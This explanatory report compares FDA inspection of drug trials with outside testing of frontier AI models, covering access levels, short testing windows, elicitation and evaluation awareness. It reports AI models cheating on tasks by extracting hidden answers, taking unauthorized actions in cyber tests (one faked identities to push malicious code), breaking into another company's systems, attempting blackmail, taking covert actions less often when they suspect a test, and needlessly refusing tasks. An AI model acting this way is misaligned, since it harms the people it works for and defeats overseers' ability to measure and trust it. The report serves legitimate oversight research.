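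They also said that an inspection's class matters less than it seems, because reviewers can exclude a site's data whatever the class. In a preliminary FDA analysis of brand-name drug applications that involved inspections from fiscal 2015 through 2019, reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more information on 21% of the applications. By comparison, 3% of inspections ended in the most serious class, though that figure counts inspections rather than applications. The agency also has patient-level data, which reviewers need in order to exclude a suspect site and check whether the drug still appears to work.

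Inspectors can do less about poor conduct when no rule forbids it. Most studies showing that a generic drug is absorbed like the original are exempt from the usual rules on following a protocol and keeping study records. GAO found that inspectors could notice failures to do either but generally couldn't cite them as violations, and that the FDA had begun revising the rules. An inspector at an AI company could have the same difficulty if the company had no duty to keep its test logs.

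### Choosing five sites out of a hundred

A trial may have dozens or hundreds of sites, and the FDA generally inspects three to five clinical investigators for each brand-name application. Suppose a trial has 100 sites, three of which falsified their data, and the agency picks five at random. The chance that all three are among the 95 sites it doesn't visit is 95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98, or about 86%, so it has about a 14% chance of visiting at least one of them. To raise that chance to 90%, inspectors would need to visit 54 sites.

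FDA staff use a computer tool to help them choose which sites to inspect. It ranks the clinical investigators in an application on 23 attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug appeared to work at their sites, how many deaths and serious harms they reported, and whether anyone had complained about them.

In the example, suppose the ranking narrows the 100 sites to 20 suspicious ones, including two of the three that falsified data. Five random picks from those 20 have a 45% chance of including at least one of the two, about three times the original chance. But if all three falsifying sites made their numbers look ordinary and stayed off the list, the chance falls to zero, which is worse than picking at random from all 100. Reserving one or two visits for randomly chosen sites would be a sensible precaution.

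Tips help inspectors find fabricated data that looks normal. The FDA's drug center receives about 600 to 800 referrals a year. Most are reports that ethics boards are required to make, but some are complaints from the public and whistleblowers. For example, a nurse might report seeing a doctor fill in charts for patients who never came, which a ranking based on the data might not reveal.

The size of a site also matters because false data from a clinic with 400 patients can change a trial's result, while false data from a clinic with four usually can't. By visiting big sites first, the FDA protects the result even if staff at small sites are just as likely to cheat.

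The possibility of an inspection can also influence clinics that inspectors never visit. Most inspections for drug applications take place after the research is over, so a doctor doesn't know during the trial whether anyone will check. Anyone who invents a patient must also invent a chart, consent form and laboratory results, and hope that nobody on the staff talks. Sponsors often pay by the patient, so the most profitable fraud is to invent many patients, but high enrollment is one of the reasons inspectors choose a clinic.

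Sponsors have their own reason to monitor their sites, because bad inspection results can make a whole trial unusable. Eight of 16 site inspections in RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban (unrelated to the rosiglitazone trial called RECORD), received the most serious classification. Inspectors found discarded medical records and evidence of falsification, and the FDA judged the entire trial unreliable.

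The amount of fraud that the threat of inspection prevents is hard to measure, because there is no record of fraud that was never committed. The odds of a visit are low. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, reported in an undated article that the FDA could inspect only about 1% of the investigators listed in new drug applications. Any deterrence probably depends more on the severity of the penalties than on the likelihood of getting caught.

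### How many inspections, and by whom

The latest full-year inspection figures are in FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. They cover all the agency's products and count inspections that received a final classification during the year, some of which took place in earlier years.

| Who or what was inspected | Inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
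|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators | 609 | 484 (79%) | 110 (18%) | 15 (2%) |
| Studies of how the body absorbs a drug | 137 | 73 (53%) | 63 (46%) | 1 (1%) |
| Sponsors and contract research organizations | 99 | 83 (84%) | 15 (15%) | 1 (1%) |
| Ethics boards and similar committees | 86 | 78 (91%) | 6 (7%) | 2 (2%) |
| All others, including animal laboratories | 145 | 98 (68%) | 44 (30%) | 3 (2%) |
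| Total | 1,076 | 816 (76%) | 238 (22%) | 22 (2%) |

The FDA also reported 75 remote assessments that year. None were of clinical investigators, down from 35 in fiscal 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency seems to have returned to visiting investigators' sites in person while still using remote checks elsewhere. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports that inspections continued at a similar pace in 2025, with more than 1,000 in the fiscal year to date. All ten warning letters the program had issued in 2025 went to investigators.

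The 2% in the most serious class is not an estimate of the share of trial sites that are seriously deficient. The FDA looks for risky sites to inspect, which should raise the figure, but inspectors miss problems and headquarters downgrades many of their recommendations, which lowers it.

GAO's main concern was staffing. Inspections of drug research in people fell from 976 in fiscal 2017 to 537 in fiscal 2022, partly because of the pandemic and partly because FDA was short of inspectors. BIMO had 102 inspectors in fiscal 2023, but FDA officials said it needed about 220. Over six years, 73 had left, some for better-paid jobs in industry. A new inspector can take up to a year to handle basic domestic visits alone and two to three years for foreign ones.

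The shortage affects drug reviews directly. From fiscal 2018 to July 2023, about 30% of inspections of clinical investigators needed extensions past the date reviewers had requested. The FDA also inspects foreign sites less than their numbers would suggest. In a subset of applications with electronic site data, about two-thirds of clinical investigators worked abroad, but roughly three-quarters of the FDA's investigator inspections from fiscal 2012 to early 2023 were in the United States. Officials said that they learn more from American sites about how a drug works alongside American medical care, and that visiting those sites is a more efficient use of inspectors' time. Even so, many of the sites behind new drugs have little chance of a visit, and no law or regulation requires the FDA to inspect any of them.

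### The Ketek safety study

Telithromycin, which Aventis sold as Ketek, is an antibiotic for respiratory infections. FDA reviewers worried that it could damage the liver, and in 2001 the agency asked for a large safety study. Aventis compared Ketek with an older antibiotic in about 24,000 patients recruited through more than 1,800 doctors. It submitted the results of the trial, Study 3014, in 2002.

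That autumn, FDA inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, about 400, in the small city of Gadsden, Alabama. They found fabricated data, and the doctor later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. David Ross, an FDA physician who had reviewed the drug, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that inspectors found serious violations at nine other sites with high enrollment, and that the agency referred four of the ten sites for criminal investigation.

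The FDA found the fraud at the Gadsden clinic because it started with the largest site. If it had picked ten of the 1,800 doctors at random, it would have had less than a 1% chance of visiting the one in Gadsden. A monitor who worked for Aventis's contractor had visited the clinic earlier, and she later told Congress that she had seen signs of fraud there and reported them. Aventis said it had not known of any fraud when it submitted the study. In a 2007 warning letter, the FDA faulted Aventis for failing to ensure proper monitoring of the study.

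The FDA handled its inspectors' findings badly. In January 2003 it presented Study 3014 to its outside advisers without mentioning them, and the advisers voted 11 to 1 for approval. The agency later said it couldn't discuss an open investigation in public. It eventually decided not to rely on the study as evidence of safety and instead used reports of side effects from countries where Ketek was already on sale. Such reports are much weaker evidence than a trial because doctors don't report every case and there is no comparison group.

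The FDA approved Ketek in April 2004. Reports of liver failure and deaths followed, and in February 2007 the agency withdrew approval for sinusitis and bronchitis, leaving pneumonia as the drug's only approved use.

### Serious findings rarely reach the journals

Doctors who read about a trial in a journal seldom learn of a bad inspection either. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) examined how often published articles mention one. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, and his students collected FDA documents dated from 1998 to 2013 through records requests, web searches and the agency's published enforcement letters. They found 421 inspections in the most serious class, which involved about 600 trials. The FDA had blacked out so much that they could identify only 101 of the trials.

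Of those, 68 had appeared in journals, and for 57 Seife could link a specific violation to the published trial. The FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of the 57 and for breaking the protocol in 42. The trials produced 78 articles, and only three (4%) mentioned the problems inspectors had found. Timing rarely explains the omission, since 59 of the articles came out at least six months after the inspection. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations.

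The sample depended on which documents the FDA had released and how heavily it had redacted them, so the 4% may not hold for all trials with serious findings. Some authors may also have removed the bad data without saying so. Some violations, such as a missing consent form, don't necessarily make a result wrong. Even so, 22 trials with evidence of false information is a lot for journals to have barely mentioned.

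Inspectors of a large trial of the blood thinner apixaban found that a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the claim that apixaban reduced deaths was no longer statistically significant. FDA investigators recommended leaving out 23 other suspect Chinese sites, and without all 24 the claim became significant again. The claim may therefore be right, but readers of the journal articles could not have known that its statistical significance depended on which sites were included. As of August 2014, the drug's official label still used the full data, including data from the site with the apparently altered records.

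Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond the original articles. In 2019, Garmendia and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that some published analyses that had pooled this apixaban trial with others reached different conclusions when it was left out.

The FDA treats the identity of an affected trial as confidential commercial information, and Seife wrote in Slate (2015) that the redactions had hidden the companies behind about 500 trials. The agency now posts the final classification of its inspections online, along with many of the observations from its Forms 483. A doctor can look up a clinical investigator's inspection results, but still has to work out which published trials included that investigator's patients.

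## The access and time AI evaluators usually get

Unlike FDA inspectors, who can enter a clinic that does not want a visit, AI evaluators normally need the developer's invitation to test a model before its release, and the developer sets most of the terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

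### How an ordinary test runs

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR lists many of these evaluations as partnerships. It tested two DeepSeek models with no company involvement, but only after DeepSeek had released them. An evaluator can't test a model without the developer's involvement if only the developer has it.

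Developers may have reasons besides goodwill to invite outside evaluators. Anthropic brings them in under the framework it uses to comply with California and EU rules, and says their findings contribute to its release decisions, but it chooses the evaluators itself.

The developer usually provides the model through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send prompts and receive replies while the model stays on the developer's computers. The evaluator may get the final model or a checkpoint, a copy saved during training. METR (2026) gave an unusually full account of what it received for its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, roughly one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also sent a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and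 told METR about incidents of misbehavior inside the company.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered none of its estimates robust. METR still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones, based on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared from tests METR had not run.

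METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR thinks such reviews are reasonable, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

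The developer then describes the test in its own system card, sometimes very briefly. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave METR's work one sentence, which said the work was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research ability. The summary for Mythos 5.1 has a nearly identical sentence, but the card also has a section of about two pages on the external testing. A reader who stops at the summary won't learn which version METR tested or how long it had.

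### Three levels of access

To compare engagements like these, Charnock and colleagues separate three dimensions of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what information the developer provides about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
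| Use of the model | Queries through an API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning toward a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
| Training data | Topics excluded; dual-use topics included; areas covered by safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the developer selected and filtered the data |
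| Setup at release | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the tests, including any conflicting results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employee access |
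| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, an evaluator can largely rule out refusals as the reason for a failed task. AL2 allows more precise measurement. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With word probabilities, the evaluator can write out that answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. AL3 adds white-box access, including gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

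Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. They think it is clear that developers could provide AL2 now. Companies have already given outsiders most of its parts, including fine-tuning and word probabilities, but the examples come from separate engagements, some several years old.

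The scheme is less helpful on time. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators at AL1 have too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, yet their table gives AL1 the same 20 business days as AL2. The figure comes from the EU code, under which 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. An evaluator can therefore have all the model access of AL1, or even parts of AL2, and still have less time than the table lists for AL1.

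METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AL1 fairly well on use of the model. OpenAI provided a version with fewer safeguards and access to the chain of thought but, judging by METR's list, no fine-tuning or word probabilities. METR got some of the information in AL1 and also learned about internal incidents, which the levels don't clearly cover. METR did not report how long the test lasted. Government testers have had some of the access in AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American testers several versions of their safety filters, the scores the filters assigned, and details of known weaknesses. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model, so AL3 was still untried. The evaluators who began working inside a few companies later that year have a different kind of arrangement.

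Extensive access of one kind only partly makes up for limited access of another. Access to word probabilities can save time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples for a precise estimate. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a full description of the training data won't make a hidden backdoor easy to find through queries alone. Similarly, an evaluator with only three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal documents.

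### Testing windows from 2025 and 2026

Developers don't always publish how long outsiders had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the cases in which a system card or an evaluator's report gives a figure. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results, and advises readers to check the originals. The table shows the entries from 2025 and 2026 for evaluators independent of the developer. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio is an organization that tests models for biological risks.

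| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Early snapshot, received 7 days before release |
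| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attempts to break safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; less time for testing |
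| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini probably agree, since 15 working days make three weeks. Only the access to GPT-5 comes close to the EU's 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint 20 working days before release, but it's unclear whether its access lasted until release, and it shared preliminary results four working days before release. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the EU figure.

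The table can't show how long evaluators usually get across the industry, because engagements with a published length may not be typical. It also shows no steady trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three during 2025, and then fell to two. But Axios' reporting suggests that time pressure continued after the last of these tests. In July 2026, some testers complained that they had days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to get.

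A longer window has a drawback, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who starts 20 business days early may test a version that differs considerably from the one the public gets. Evaluators could start with an early checkpoint and repeat their most important tests on the final one, but they would need access at both times.

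Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued on X that the deadline for outside testing should come before a model's release, because the model can do harm during training or internal testing. That month, for example, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo, which looks for deception and other signs that a model is working against its users or developer, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Apollo couldn't get meaningful results because the model was too aware that it was being tested. Further experiments might have helped, but Apollo expected them to take a long time to develop. It decided not to give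 a formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card, which the post quotes.

According to the post, Anthropic buried this outcome as a procedural footnote. That's a little unfair, since Anthropic's card has a separate section on Apollo's testing, about a page long. Still, a reader who sees Apollo listed among the external testers might assume that it found nothing wrong, when Apollo had reached no formal conclusion.

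Apollo had at most twelve days to discover the problem, design new experiments and run them. It's hard to know how much a longer window would have helped, because a model that often recognizes tests is difficult to assess on any schedule, and even 20 business days might not have been enough. Anthropic's staff may have been in a hurry too, as their card has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

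### Shared endpoints and rate limits

Evaluators can also reach a usage limit before they run out of time. Axios reported that they often share one API endpoint, the address to which their software sends requests, with other testers. The developer caps how much work the endpoint will accept, so evaluators soon reach the limit and can't run large tests before release.

Suppose an evaluator wants a model to try each of 200 tasks twenty times, for a total of 4,000 runs. If each run takes two hours and the rate limit allows five runs at once, the test would take about 67 days. In a five-day window, the evaluator could finish only 300 runs, or fewer than two tries per task. With room for 170 runs at once, the full test would take about two days. Readers therefore need to know both the length of the window and the rate limit to judge how much testing an evaluator could do.

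Evaluators also face some obstacles unrelated to the developer's terms. Harder tests use more computing power, and evaluators may have to pay for the material that goes into them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

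### Who gets an invitation

AISI had regularly tested Anthropic's models before release. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, although American organizations had access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, and the reason was unconfirmed. A British government spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

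Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to give these models to AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that a senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By October 11 it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

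These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the companies didn't publicly confirm them at the time. But they fit a wider pattern. Two months earlier, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator may now need the US government's approval as well as the developer's goodwill.

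Evaluators without an invitation can test the public version after release, but a different model may answer some of their prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when several independent organizations tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused some of their test prompts and Anthropic's filters sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so some evaluators held back their private test questions.

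Outsiders can't always find out who has special access. In a discussion of the forum post *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter wrote that Apollo could not use Fable without its strict filters on AI research. A METR employee wrote that working under those filters permanently would badly hurt METR's ability to measure AI research skills, but that METR had not publicly stated its level of access, except for models it had already reported on. Another commenter defended such silence, arguing that evaluators currently rely on developers' goodwill and that if others learned of special access, they would pester the developer for it too. Others objected that an evaluator should be able to complain publicly about inadequate access.

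### What developers have opened up, and at what cost

Some developers have given evaluators much more than basic API access. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response to their findings. METR credited OpenAI with sharing internal incidents that reflected poorly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and called the evaluation "an excellent step forward".

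Giving evaluators access takes up developers' staff time. Anthropic has said that its employees had to provide significant science and engineering support for an early collaboration with METR. Charnock and colleagues add that developers have to set up security measures and supervise the evaluators, and that a long test can delay a release. They think standard terms and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden. These suggestions are sensible, but developers haven't published figures showing how large the burden is.

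Testing a model without safeguards can also be dangerous. In 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, AISI recorded a total of 19 unauthorized actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent made up identities to persuade the maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept malicious code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, which testers have good reason to do when looking for hidden dangers. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behavior, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. Nobody has publicly linked this episode to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later.

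### The FDA's position on the same four points

For a drug, the law and the FDA determine who gets access, so a sponsor can't choose a friendlier reviewer or leave the agency out of one application. An AI developer can generally do both with its evaluators, though the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a government can influence the choice.

The FDA gets the evidence from the sponsor's trials, while an AI evaluator gets the model and has to generate new evidence, usually without the full records of the developer's tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, whereas an FDA reviewer would have the results themselves.

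An FDA review takes six to ten months, while most of the documented AI tests lasted one to three weeks, though AI tests are also much quicker to run. More importantly, a drug can't be sold until its review ends, whereas an AI evaluator's time usually ends when the developer is ready to release the model, even if the evaluator hasn't finished.

A sponsor that refuses the FDA access can have its application rejected, but a developer that turns an evaluator away can usually release the model anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The METR employee in the forum discussion guessed that if a developer denied METR access it needed, METR would complain to the developer and say so publicly once the model was out, and that it would go to the government if it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe.

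## What limited access and developer-controlled elicitation can hide

A drug trial's protocol states the dose, so the FDA can check that patients took enough of the drug for it to have an effect. Tests of AI models have no comparable standard for elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it, and a reader who doesn't know how hard they tried can't tell which. Even a thorough test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers may not notice this.

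### The choices behind a score

When a developer tests its own model, its staff make every choice that affects the score. An outside evaluator makes some of these choices, but within limits the developer sets. The table lists the main choices. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds the results back to it. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and testers usually cap how many it can use on a task.

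| Choice | How it can change the score | Who decides in an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | A model may refuse a task, or ask a question instead of attempting it | Evaluator |
| Tools and scaffold | A model that can run code or keep notes can check its work and correct mistakes | Evaluator, if the interface allows it |
| Attempts per task | More attempts raise the chance of at least one success | Evaluator, up to the rate limit |
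| Token budget | A low cap cuts off long tasks before the model can finish | Evaluator, up to the rate limit and its own funds |
| Fine-tuning | A little extra training can bring out abilities that prompts don't | Developer must permit it |
| Helpful-only version | Refusals no longer look like inability | Developer must provide it |
| Scoring rules | Cheating may count as success, as failure or not at all | Evaluator |

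Changing only the instructions can affect how many tasks a model attempts. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small neural networks that predict whether patients will die after a brain hemorrhage, and asked it to find or repair flaws in them. When the only standing instruction was to answer the user's request, the model declined 17 of 21 tasks, usually on the grounds that the question was too imprecise to have a definite answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. A tester who had stopped after the first round might have concluded that the model couldn't do this work.

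### How much AISI gained from larger budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* contains the clearest recent measurement of how elicitation affects a dangerous ability. AISI gave models short hacking tasks and estimated the models' time horizons, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

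AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, using the lower cap. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months at that rate, so raising the cap changed the estimate about as much as a year of new models would have. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher cap. A developer that keeps using an old token cap may therefore understate its models' abilities by more with each release.

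A low token cap affects long tasks most, because they need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of its simulated networks. None of the models AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget can also determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with the security company Irregular, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the rate rises evenly with each doubling, this model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. A developer that had set its threshold at 20% and stopped testing at 2 million tokens would report that the model was well below the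 threshold.

An attacker wouldn't need much money or skill to use the larger token budget. AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special technical ability from the operator. The costs add up for an evaluator, since 4,000 runs at $10 each come to $40,000, but a developer can easily afford that.

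Extra tokens don't always help. AISI found that they helped most when a model could check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI has kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens, along with a simple scaffold, for some of its published measurements, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, though, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

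### Spotting weak elicitation in a report

Readers can sometimes tell from a published report that the testers didn't try very hard to get the model's best performance. The model may have had only one attempt at each task, or lacked a tool that any real user would have. The testers may have counted correct answers in the wrong format as failures, or let the model stop early without asking it to continue.

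*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) includes an example from Google DeepMind. In its only test of AI research ability, the company first gave a model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Comparing scores from different testers can also reveal weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, so they can't show how common weak elicitation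 is.

Most reports don't contain enough information for this kind of check. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that most evaluation reports omit even the level and type of access evaluators had. Developers' safety policies can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one policy fairly good marks for promising to use techniques such as fine-tuning and for linking testers' effort to attackers' resources. But the policy doesn't specify the resources it assumes attackers have or how much computing power the fine-tuning will use.

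Even careful evaluators don't always put the same effort into every model. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. METR treats the resulting time horizons as lower bounds.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 4 of 50 hacking tasks. That score could come from a weak test or a thorough one. If the model had one attempt at each task, a small token budget and no way to run code, a criminal with a few hundred dollars could probably get it to solve more. If skilled testers fine-tuned a helpful-only version, gave it 20 attempts at each task, and kept raising the token budget until the score stopped rising, the model probably can't solve many more than 4.

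### High scores that depend on special conditions

Skeptics who suspect hype have the opposite concern, that testers tried so hard that the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most news coverage of Anthropic's study of models that resort to blackmail failed to emphasize that the researchers had set out to make a model commit blackmail and had tried repeatedly. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that it is easy to steer a model toward a result that makes headlines. Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme examples show what a model can do under specific circumstances, even if they don't prove that it will do so in practice.

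That reply works for claims about what a model can do, but not for claims about how often it will do it. If a model has a 1-in-200 chance of attempting blackmail each time researchers run a scenario, 200 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one attempt. To judge how worrying an attempt is, a reader needs to know how many runs ended without one and how many other scenarios the researchers tried and dropped.

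Scoring rules can also inflate a result. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A developer could have published only the number that suited it, whether it wanted the model to look harmless or impressive.

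### Models that recognize a test

More attempts and tokens won't help an evaluator much if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. This is a particular problem for evaluators who look for deception, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators usually check whether a model has recognized a test by reading its chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it.

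In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models represented internally with what they wrote. They used pairs of prompts to build a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to distinguish real users' messages from standard test questions.

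Heidari and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random example of what it is meant to detect higher than a random example of anything else. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A language model processes text through a series of stages called layers, and at the best layer the probe scored above 0.7 for all six models. But when another AI model graded the six models' written answers for signs of awareness, it found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's readings also hardly predicted which answers would contain such signs.

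The probe might have picked up some differences in style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary users' messages. Still, the result suggests that a chain of thought with no mention of testing is weak evidence that the model classifies the prompt as real use.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how test awareness affected a model built to study it. The model produced a particular marker more often when the researchers added a line to its instructions saying that this was an evaluation, and almost never when they wrote that it wasn't. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Adding these lines worked better than changing the model's activations directly, and an evaluator with black-box access could do it. A more capable model might not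 believe the lines, though.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argues that test awareness makes black-box results less informative, because a deceptive model could behave well during the test and differently after release. Its most direct evidence is an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of the model o3 and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% rate would have missed almost half of the covert actions o3 took without those thoughts.

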